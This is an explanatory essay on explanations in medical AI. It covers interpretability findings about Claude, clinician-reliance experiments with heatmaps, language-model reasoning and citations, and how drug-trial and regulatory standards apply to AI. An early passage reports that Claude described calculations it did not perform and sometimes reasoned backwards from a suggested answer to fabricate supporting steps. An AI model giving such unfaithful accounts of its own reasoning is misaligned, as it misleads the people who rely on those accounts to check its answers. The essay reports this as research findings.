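In one case, researchers could compare a model's explanation with evidence of its internal calculation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two processes running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

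When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The team suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, but learned to add through a separate process during training.

The explanation justifies the answer, since anyone who follows it will get 95. In the terms Babic, Cohen and Savulescu later used, it gives a normative reason but not the motivating one. The omission hardly matters for a sum, which anyone can check, but it would matter for a prognosis.

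Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, when asked for the cosine of a large number, sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. If the question included a suggested answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to find steps that would lead there. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step that Claude's written reasoning described.

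### Testing an explanation inside the network

These findings come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal parts of a network and what they do. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains very little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model that imitates much of Claude's internal activity with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers that end in 6. The team labelled features by reading the texts that activated them, then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

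The resulting diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers alter the corresponding activity inside Claude and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. For example, Claude was given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas and correctly completed it with "Austin". The diagram suggested that Claude first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the activity for Dallas weakened the activity for Texas but hardly affected the activity for naming a capital, as the diagram also predicted.

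Another test involved the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The team found it active where no sum was visible, as Claude completed a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal. Claude gave the year as 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude gave 1998 instead. This is strong evidence that the feature does this addition, because the change in the last digit to 8 would otherwise be hard to explain.

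Results from this method can also contradict researchers' expectations. When Claude wrote a rhyming poem, researchers found that features for a possible rhyme, "rabbit", were active before it began the line that ended with that word. They had expected Claude to write such poems one word at a time, without planning. After they suppressed these features, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit".

In a medical example, the researchers told Claude about a woman who was thirty weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to ask about. Claude suggested disturbed vision, a sign of a dangerous complication called preeclampsia. The question did not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits gallbladder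 and bile duct problems, a possibility it had also represented. The preeclampsia features were therefore a cause of its original suggestion, which its written answer alone could not have established.

The example was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against drawing clinical conclusions from it. In another case, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, Claude suggested asking about chest pain. The answer would help distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery, but the team could not tell from the diagram whether Claude had compared the two.

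The method has more general limits. The team got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are selected successes that show a small part of what happened inside the model. The replacement model leaves some of Claude's activity unexplained. It also copies Claude's attention patterns, which move information between words, so the method doesn't explain how those patterns arise. A successful alteration shows that a feature was one cause of the output, but there may be others. In the Dallas example, Claude also reached Austin by a shortcut that skipped the intermediate step of Texas. Anthropic says people needed a few hours to understand the diagrams for prompts of only tens of words, while the reasoning of modern models can run to thousands.

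Researchers have more than one account of how language models do something as basic as addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. A point moving along a helix advances in one direction while it rotates, and the rotation can track the last digit like the hand of a clock with ten hours. If the hand starts at 6 and moves 9 places, it ends at 5. This account may be compatible with what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, but the two accounts divide the calculation into different parts.

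A complete explanation is possible for very small networks. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) propose that a model should count as trustworthy only if people have verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases, and know of no way it fails. They trained a small model that meets this standard for adding whole numbers, where each step can be verified against exact rules. Nobody has such rules for recognising preeclampsia, so even with a complete description of a model's method, doctors would still have to judge whether it was sound.

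## Do explanations help people rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong?

Doctors can misread a faithful explanation, ignore it, or accept a bad one because it sounds convincing. Researchers therefore also test explanations on the people who receive them. In many studies, participants report how much they trust the system, but more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. A better goal is appropriate reliance, following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

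### Why more trust is not the goal

Suppose a clinician decides 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from an AI system. Without explanations, the clinician follows 75% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, the clinician follows 90% of both. In a yes-or-no case, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer, so:

correct decisions = correct advice followed + wrong advice rejected

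| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right in 80 cases | 60 + 10 = 70 | 72 + 2 = 74 |
| AI right in 50 cases | 37.5 + 25 = 62.5 | 45 + 5 = 50 |

The explanations make the clinician trust the AI more in both rows, which improves decisions when the AI is right and worsens them when it is wrong. At these rates, the explanations increase the total number of correct decisions only if the AI is right in at least 73 of the 100 cases. Even when it is right in 80 and the total improves, the clinician rejects only 2 of the 20 wrong answers, compared with 10 without explanations.

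A clinician who followed all of the better system's advice would make 80 correct decisions, more than 74. To do better than the AI, the clinician has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If explanations led the clinician to follow 90% of the correct advice and only 20% of the wrong advice, they would make 88 correct decisions.

Researchers cannot test whether explanations help people reject wrong advice if all the advice in their experiment is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) describes such an experiment and acknowledges this limitation. With that design, anything that persuades people to follow the advice will raise their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content.

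### Accurate and biased advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave clinicians both good and bad advice from an AI model in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. They also saw the model's ratings of how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that the team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations as well and 231 to see only the ratings. The explanations were heatmaps of the patients' chest X-rays.

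Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. Advice from models that the team had deliberately biased, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points.

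Biased advice lowered accuracy by 9.1 points when it came with heatmaps and by slightly more when it didn't. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss in arguing that transparency can be counterproductive, but the biased advice caused the loss, and the heatmaps did little to prevent it.

The heatmaps correctly showed that a model was using irrelevant information, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. But to recognise the problem, a clinician had to notice that the bright area was bone, work out that the model was probably responding to the patient's age, and realise that age alone is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. Jabbour similarly said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means.

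### Small gains from marked images

Other experiments with images have found small benefits on average. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, though chance could explain the last increase.

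Dermatologists benefited somewhat more from explanations in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless lesions, was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Of the 76 participants, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of these changes are probably chance, since individual scores vary from one set of images to the next, but clearly not everyone benefited.

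In another experiment, 220 American physicians read eight chest X-rays with advice from an invented AI system. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the relevant parts of the image, while others saw a typical image of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was correct, the physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time and the others 85.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that chance could explain. The physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether or not it was correct. Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

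These results suggest that explanations can make people more willing to follow advice without making them better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this directly with explanations in ordinary language. Participants followed 74.6% of correct advice with explanations, compared with 69.9% without them. They overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that chance could explain. Overall reliance became slightly more appropriate, but the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, describe an earlier study in which radiologists who saw heatmaps made more accurate diagnoses overall but overruled the system's mistakes less often.

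A scoping review from 2026, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. These counts don't reflect the size of each study or of its effect. In the same review, wrong advice had a much more consistent effect than explanations did, lowering clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies.

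### Explanations written by language models

Written reasons should be easier to examine than a coloured image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and showed them all the same 20 cases. One group worked without AI advice. The other three received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, each in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

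The group that saw the reasoning did best, with 12.2 percentage points more correct diagnoses than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). It also did 7.2 points better than the group that saw a single diagnosis, but this estimate is less certain (0.3 to 14.2). The list of five diagnoses brought no clear benefit.

Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning format still had an advantage after statistical adjustment for this difference. But the advantage was no longer statistically significant among cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. That comparison used fewer cases and left out those where the format might have mattered most, so it does not settle whether better advice explains the whole advantage.

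In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw the model's reasoning followed its wrong advice 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis with a brief text followed wrong advice 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the text was also wrong, so the reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting wrong advice than a single diagnosis did. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses accepted a wrong first suggestion at least 63% of the time, perhaps because five options looked like a complete set. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct the model's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list.

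Mistakes in the reasoning also seem to have made little difference. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94.0% of the time when it contained mistakes. They may have judged the diagnoses from the scans and paid little attention to the reasoning.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

A language model can also cite sources for its answer. In Babic, Cohen and Savulescu's terms, a citation offers a justification for the answer, not an account of how the model reached it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called CORA, which searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they first gave their own answer, then saw CORA's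 answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. To assess how well they relied on CORA, the team looked at two sets of decisions. In the first, the physician began with a wrong answer and CORA was right, so the physician should have switched. In the second, the physician began with the right answer and CORA was wrong, so the physician should have kept the original answer. This leaves out cases where the physician had already reached CORA's answer independently, which would look like reliance but are not.

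| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A source can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to establish the answer.

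In the same table, the physicians more often relied on CORA too little than too much, although the paper's title emphasises false reliance. They abandoned a correct answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times and kept a wrong answer when CORA was right 61 times. Even when no source seemed supportive, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements in the table, so physicians who rejected its answer because a source was unconvincing were wrong more often than not. If they had always switched to CORA's answer, they would have been right in 171 of the table's 219 cases rather than 141.

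The experiment does not prove that the citations caused these decisions. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer plausible may have rated its sources more generously. No comparison group saw answers without citations, and some physicians might have corrected themselves only because they had a second chance. To separate these possibilities, Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or only share their topic.

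### When explanations help

In principle, an explanation should help most when it makes the answer easier to check. Suppose a program advises against giving a patient a certain drug. If it reports only a high risk score, the doctor has to review the whole record to judge the advice. If it states that the patient's potassium was dangerously high this morning, the doctor can look up the test result in seconds and reject the advice if the result belongs to someone else. The heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment did not allow such a quick check, because clinicians still had to work out what the bright areas meant.

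Similar past cases also give people something to compare with the advice. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises experiments by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts predicted a person's income from a table of facts or classified short texts. Some worked without AI, some saw AI advice with the important features highlighted, and some saw it with similar examples. Only the examples improved overall performance. In the income task, people who saw highlighted features did worse on average than those without AI. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) adds that highlighted features tended to make people follow wrong predictions about income. This makes sense because a highlighted feature only shows what the model used, whereas two similar people whose income differs from the prediction give the user a reason to doubt it.

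An explanation can also help by showing that the AI's reason for its answer is bad. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025), people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. In some tasks, both they and the AI were wrong at first, but people moved towards the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong answer. They could read the reports themselves, which may have made the AI's mistakes easier to spot than they would be with an X-ray.

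Explanations don't help if people do not read them, or read them only to confirm what they already think. Mohammad Naiseh and colleagues observed both habits among physicians and pharmacists who prescribed cancer drugs. They skipped explanations that were long, seemed redundant or delayed the decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, links excessive reliance to very reassuring explanations and to time pressure. One remedy is to prompt people to review the case deliberately. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) recounts a study in which users often followed even wrong suggestions unless the software did this. But doctors who skip explanations to save time may not welcome an extra step.

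The effect of explanations also depends on the user's experience. The same paper cites a study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts gained no significant benefit. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, in which language models wrote some of the explanations. People without medical training became more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. These findings are compatible because people who know little about a task make more mistakes without advice, and so gain more from correct advice, but are also less able to recognise wrong advice.

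### Stated trust

Studies that measure trust report more favourable results for explanations than studies that measure decisions. In the systematic review of medical imaging, explanations increased trust in 24 of 33 assessments. Results were more mixed in an earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024). Rosenbacke and colleagues screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found only ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation, and three found no effect or reached no clear conclusion.

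All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. One had two participants, and another did not report how many it had. The largest surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered the AI's results more explainable were more willing to trust and use it. But physicians who like AI may give it higher ratings on every question, so this does not prove that explanations caused the trust. None of the studies assessed how much trust the system deserved. One of the two with mixed results, by Naiseh's team, came closest to addressing appropriate reliance. Clinicians in that study accepted recommendations more readily when they came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations.

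Trust can change without any measured change in decisions. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, showed 22 general practitioners explanations as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The doctors trusted and liked the highlighted text most, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. This result is of limited use because they were right more than 95% of the time and had little room to improve.

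The opposite happened in the experiment with the eight chest X-rays, where physicians made better use of correct advice when they saw boxes, but did not rate the advice as significantly more useful or report more confidence in their diagnoses. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* also cites evidence that clinicians may say they are sceptical of AI advice but still rely on it.

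*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI's diagnoses by 17.5% on average. Clinicians could see whether the AI's confidence in each prediction was high or low, but their average trust score was almost the same for high-confidence predictions (6.95) as for low-confidence ones (6.96). They trusted the AI more when it agreed with them (7.55 on average) than when it did not (4.8). If clinicians trust a system mainly when it confirms their own opinion, it will rarely correct their mistakes.

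### What clinicians say they want

In interviews, clinicians often ask for explanations. Among acute-care staff surveyed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. The gap between these figures does not measure the effect of explanations, because one is about what increases trust and the other is about how good AI is. The paper nevertheless takes the gap to suggest that trust depends on transparency. One nurse reported trusting AI only "50%" and still reasoning through each case independently.

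Clinicians also want explanations that resemble their own way of working. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried a model that suggests which treatment programme a patient needs. The psychologists valued charts of the model's uncertainty, lists of the factors for and against each suggestion, and scores in a format they already used. They were willing to rely on the model only for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview, and they wanted continuing data on its performance in addition to explanations.

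Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 HIV care providers, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. They wanted the system to explain its predictions and help them decide how to respond. They also stressed patients' social circumstances, which were central to their own assessments of risk. But they were responding to a mock-up with three prepared cases and no running model. The interviews are good evidence of what these providers would look for in a system, but not of whether they would reject a wrong prediction.

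People do not reliably prefer the most informative explanation. Haas and colleagues showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular professionals three explanations of the same prediction. Most preferred the SHAP chart because it was easy to read. They valued the counterfactual explanation because it suggested possible actions, and found the third, a simple rule called an anchor, too superficial. Yet counterfactuals show more reliably than SHAP scores how the prediction would change if the patient's results changed.

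In focus groups reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* (2025), some clinicians noted that their own decisions are not always fully explainable, and that a very accurate but unexplained AI output might sometimes be preferable. One group also worried that young clinicians would trust AI too much.

### Simulated patients and rare mistakes

Nearly all the experiments used written cases or stored images, so no patient's health depended on the answer. This could bias the results in either direction. On a real ward, a doctor might check the advice more carefully because a mistake could kill someone, or less carefully because other patients are waiting. A doctor can also examine the patient or order another test, which may reveal a mistake that no explanation would. Jabbour's experiment is good evidence that clinicians can miss a model's bias even when a heatmap shows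 it, but its figure of 11.3 points is not an estimate of the harm such a model would do in a hospital, because estimating that would require trials that follow real patients.

The experiments were also short. Doctors who use the same system for a year may learn which of its answers tend to be wrong, with or without explanations. In Chanda and colleagues' study, nobody told the physicians whether an answer was correct, so they could not learn this.

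The amount of wrong advice is also artificial. Researchers chose it in several of the experiments, and the example of the 100 cases shows how much a total score depends on it. Separate results for correct and wrong advice are more useful, because a hospital can combine them with its own system's error rate.

But the separate figures for wrong advice often rest on very few decisions. The 35% rate at which physicians kept their correct answer (8 of 23 cases) has a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists saw step-by-step reasoning for a wrong diagnosis in only four cases, so an unusual case could have shifted the result considerably. The problem grows as AI improves, since a clinician who sees 20 answers from a system that is right 95% of the time will encounter one mistake on average. To study how people respond to mistakes, researchers must then recruit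 many more clinicians or plant errors, which may be easier or harder to notice than the system's own.

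## Which standards of medical science carry over to AI, and where does the comparison fail?

Experiments with stored cases can show how doctors respond to an AI system, but regulators do not approve new drugs on that kind of evidence. A drug has to pass a series of tests on patients, and the regulator then decides which uses its maker may sell it for. Boge and Mosig ask why anyone should hold medical AI to much weaker standards than the rest of modern medicine. Most drug standards have a counterpart for AI. They fit well for a program that does one job and stays the same, but badly for a general-purpose model that developers replace every few months.

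### Before the large trial

Drug companies test in stages so that few people take a drug while its risks are still uncertain. After laboratory and animal studies, they give it to a few dozen people to find a safe dose, then to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and finally to hundreds or thousands in randomised trials. AI developers can test in similar stages. They can try a system on stored records, then run it on live data from a ward without showing anyone the output, then let a few doctors use it, and only then begin a large trial.

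Each stage of testing a medical AI system can reveal a different fault. Tests on stored records show whether the system separates sick patients from healthy ones. A silent run, in which the system processes live data but doctors don't see its output, shows whether it still does so when blood results arrive late or not at all. Early use by a few doctors shows whether they understand the output and have time to read it.

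Regulators approve a drug for stated uses, meaning a disease, a dose and a group of patients. London wants similar limits for AI, but these must also cover the equipment and the user. A program found to be accurate on screening mammograms, which come mostly from women without symptoms, has not been shown to be accurate for women who visit a clinic because they have found a lump. Stating the use lets a doctor see when the test results no longer apply, though it does not reveal faults in the program.

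Companies usually run large drug trials at many hospitals, often in several countries. The AI counterpart is external validation, testing a model on data from places or periods not represented in its training data. Zech and colleagues did this when they tested their pneumonia network on X-rays from Indiana. In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues also want researchers to report subgroup results, how they handled missing data, and calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 20% risk of a bad outcome, about 20% of them have that outcome.

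Suppose a model used at a new hospital ranks transplant patients as well as before but predicts twice the true risk for each one. Its AUC does not change, because AUC depends only on the ranking. But a surgeon who declines any organ with a predicted risk of failure above 30% would decline one whose true risk is 16%, because its predicted risk is 32%.

### Randomised trials of AI

A test on stored data shows only that a system's output is associated with disease. To learn how using the system affects patients, researchers have to randomly assign which patients' doctors receive it. Boge and Mosig describe this as a step up Pearl's "ladder of causation", from association to intervention.

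In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) found 86 trials, published between January 2018 and November 2023, in which a machine-learning system influenced the care of real patients. The main result favoured the AI in 70 of them (81%), of which 65 showed an improvement and five showed that the AI was not worse by more than a set margin.

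These trials are weaker evidence than the 81% makes them seem. The median trial had 359 patients, and 63% took place at a single centre. The main outcome in 46 trials concerned diagnosis, such as how many growths a doctor found in the bowel, and finding more growths helps patients only if some of the extra ones would have done harm. Thirty-seven trials were in gastroenterology, and four groups ran 24 of those. Of the 52 trials that measured time, 18 found that the AI reduced it and 13 found that the AI increased it.

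Eight of the 16 trials with an unfavourable main result reported a significant improvement in some secondary outcome. Such findings are weak evidence, because researchers who check ten independent outcomes of a useless system at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

Failed trials may also go unpublished. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* found 65 published trials and 104 registered ones that were still running or unpublished. These numbers don't show how many of the 104 failed.

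More recent counts are somewhat less favourable. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) searched up to January 2026 and found 54 trials, of which 40 (74%) had positive results. Its criteria differed from those of Han and colleagues, so we can't tell from the two reviews whether the number of trials or their success rate is changing. In 12 of the 54 trials, the comparison group received nothing or went on a waiting list, which is an easy standard to beat. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found 19 primary care trials with a median of 335 participants, and 11 of the 19 were positive.

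The lack of replication is a more serious gap. Ceccarelli and colleagues found no two trials that tested the same AI system in the same clinical setting. Doctors usually want to see a drug succeed in more than one trial before they rely on it, because a single positive result may be luck.

### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, the largest of the well-known AI trials, tested software for reading mammograms in the Swedish screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned women to one of two ways of having their mammograms read, although Boge and Mosig call the study retrospective. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also helped them detect suspicious findings.

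The researchers checked early that the software was not making screening worse. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that after the first 80,033 women, radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just small enough that it could be due to chance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for more than 105,900 women. The table combines these results with the detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that the AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

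| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. The team aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since the upper limit is below 1.20, the result met the team's criterion. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

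The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful reading. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

If the AI had found the same 6.4 cancers but left interval cancers at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening. That part would have appeared even if none of the extra cancers would ever have made anyone ill. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks it unlikely that they were all harmless, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

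The trial is still good evidence for London's position. Swedish hospitals learned that they can cut almost half of the reading work without missing many more cancers, and they did not need to know how the network computes its score to learn this. But the result depends on how hospitals read mammograms as well as on the program. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so most hospitals have no second reading to cut.

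### An alert that reduced deaths

Researchers in Taiwan tested software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warns the doctor if it predicts a hospital patient is at high risk of dying. The trial, described in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the others, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. That is about one fewer death per 140 patients. Most of the benefit was among patients the software had classed as high-risk, whose death rate was 31% lower with the alert. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, notes that none of 88 earlier randomised AI trials had used deaths as its main outcome.

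*A large-scale RCT study in Taiwan reveals that an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram*, a summary of the trial, reports that patients flagged by the AI alert received more intensive care and that cardiac deaths among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. Nobody yet knows exactly how the alert saved lives. The difference is so large that other researchers should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the result.

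A hospital that wants to copy this success needs to know why the alert helps, which is a different question from why the network gives a patient a high score. If the alert works by getting patients into intensive care, it will not help a hospital with no free intensive care beds. Even a perfect explanation of the network would not reveal this.

Other alerts have had less effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a trial of software meant to detect hearts that pump weakly. About 17% of patients in each group later had a heart ultrasound, and death rates were nearly the same (4.3% with the software, 4.5% without). In another trial, an alert for an irregular heartbeat led doctors to prescribe more blood thinners, but strokes and deaths did not clearly fall. Researchers who measured only prescriptions would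 have considered that alert a success.

### Reporting and monitoring

Doctors can judge a trial only if its report contains enough detail. Three sets of reporting rules cover different stages of AI research. TRIPOD+AI is for studies that develop or validate prediction models, DECIDE-AI is for early use by a small number of doctors, and CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, is for randomised trials. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the software they used, how they handled poor-quality inputs, what users did with the output, and what errors occurred. A reader can then see, for example, whether a trial excluded every blurred image. None of the three sets of rules requires an explanation of how the model reaches its output.

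Of the 63 trials in Han and colleagues' review that appeared from 2021 onwards, only 12 cited the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline, though some of the others may have reported the same details without citing it. Blackman and Veerapen argue that doctors can appraise a black box by examining how its makers developed and tested it, as they would with a drug trial, but doctors can do this only if the makers publish that information.

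Monitoring continues after approval because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no cases. Monitoring an AI system means comparing its outputs with what later turned out to be true, which can reveal rare errors and a gradual decline in accuracy as patients or equipment change.

An effective alert is difficult to monitor in this way. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 20% of the patients it flags will die under ordinary care. Doctors respond to the alerts, and only 10% die. The model now appears to overstate the risk, although it is working as intended. If the developers retrain it on these records, it will learn that such patients are fairly safe and may stop flagging them. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk went wrong for the same reason. People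 who monitor an alert therefore need to record what doctors did in response and what happened to the patient.

### When to require an explanation

Drug regulators can approve a drug without knowing how it works. American rules require the drug's label to summarise what researchers know about its mechanism of action, or to state that the mechanism is unknown. An AI developer could meet an equivalent requirement today by stating which input features the system relies on, what evidence supports this, and what remains unknown.

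Knowledge of a mechanism matters more when regulators have to decide about cases the trials didn't cover. For example, they sometimes approve a drug for children based largely on trials in adults, if they have good reason to think the disease and the drug behave similarly in both. By the same reasoning, the case for requiring an explanation of an AI system is strongest when people want to use it in conditions nobody can test, or have to act on its output before anyone can check it, as with a prognosis. The case is weak for a program like the Swedish one, which has already passed a large trial and which hospitals can test on their own mammograms. Waiting for an explanation before using it would have taken up a great deal of radiologists' time with little benefit to patients.

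The type of explanation should also suit the use. Mattioli and Pelillo suggest that scores for each feature may be enough to communicate a risk, but that a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation. However, a counterfactual explanation of the model is not enough to justify an intervention. It may show that the predicted risk would fall if the patient's cholesterol were lower, but a drug trial is needed to find out whether a cholesterol drug would help the patient.

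A regulator that requires an explanation also has to say how developers should test it. Developers could alter the input or measure the tissue again, as in FXAI. They could also use the explanation to predict where the system will fail, record the prediction, and then run the system at new hospitals. This last test bears most directly on safety, because a hospital wants an explanation mainly to foresee failures.

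### What regulators ask for

Regulators in the United States and Europe treat most medical AI as a device, which faces lighter requirements than a drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers seldom need a randomised trial to show this. Han and colleagues noted in 2024 that only a few of the nearly 300 AI devices they counted as FDA-authorised had been tested in one.

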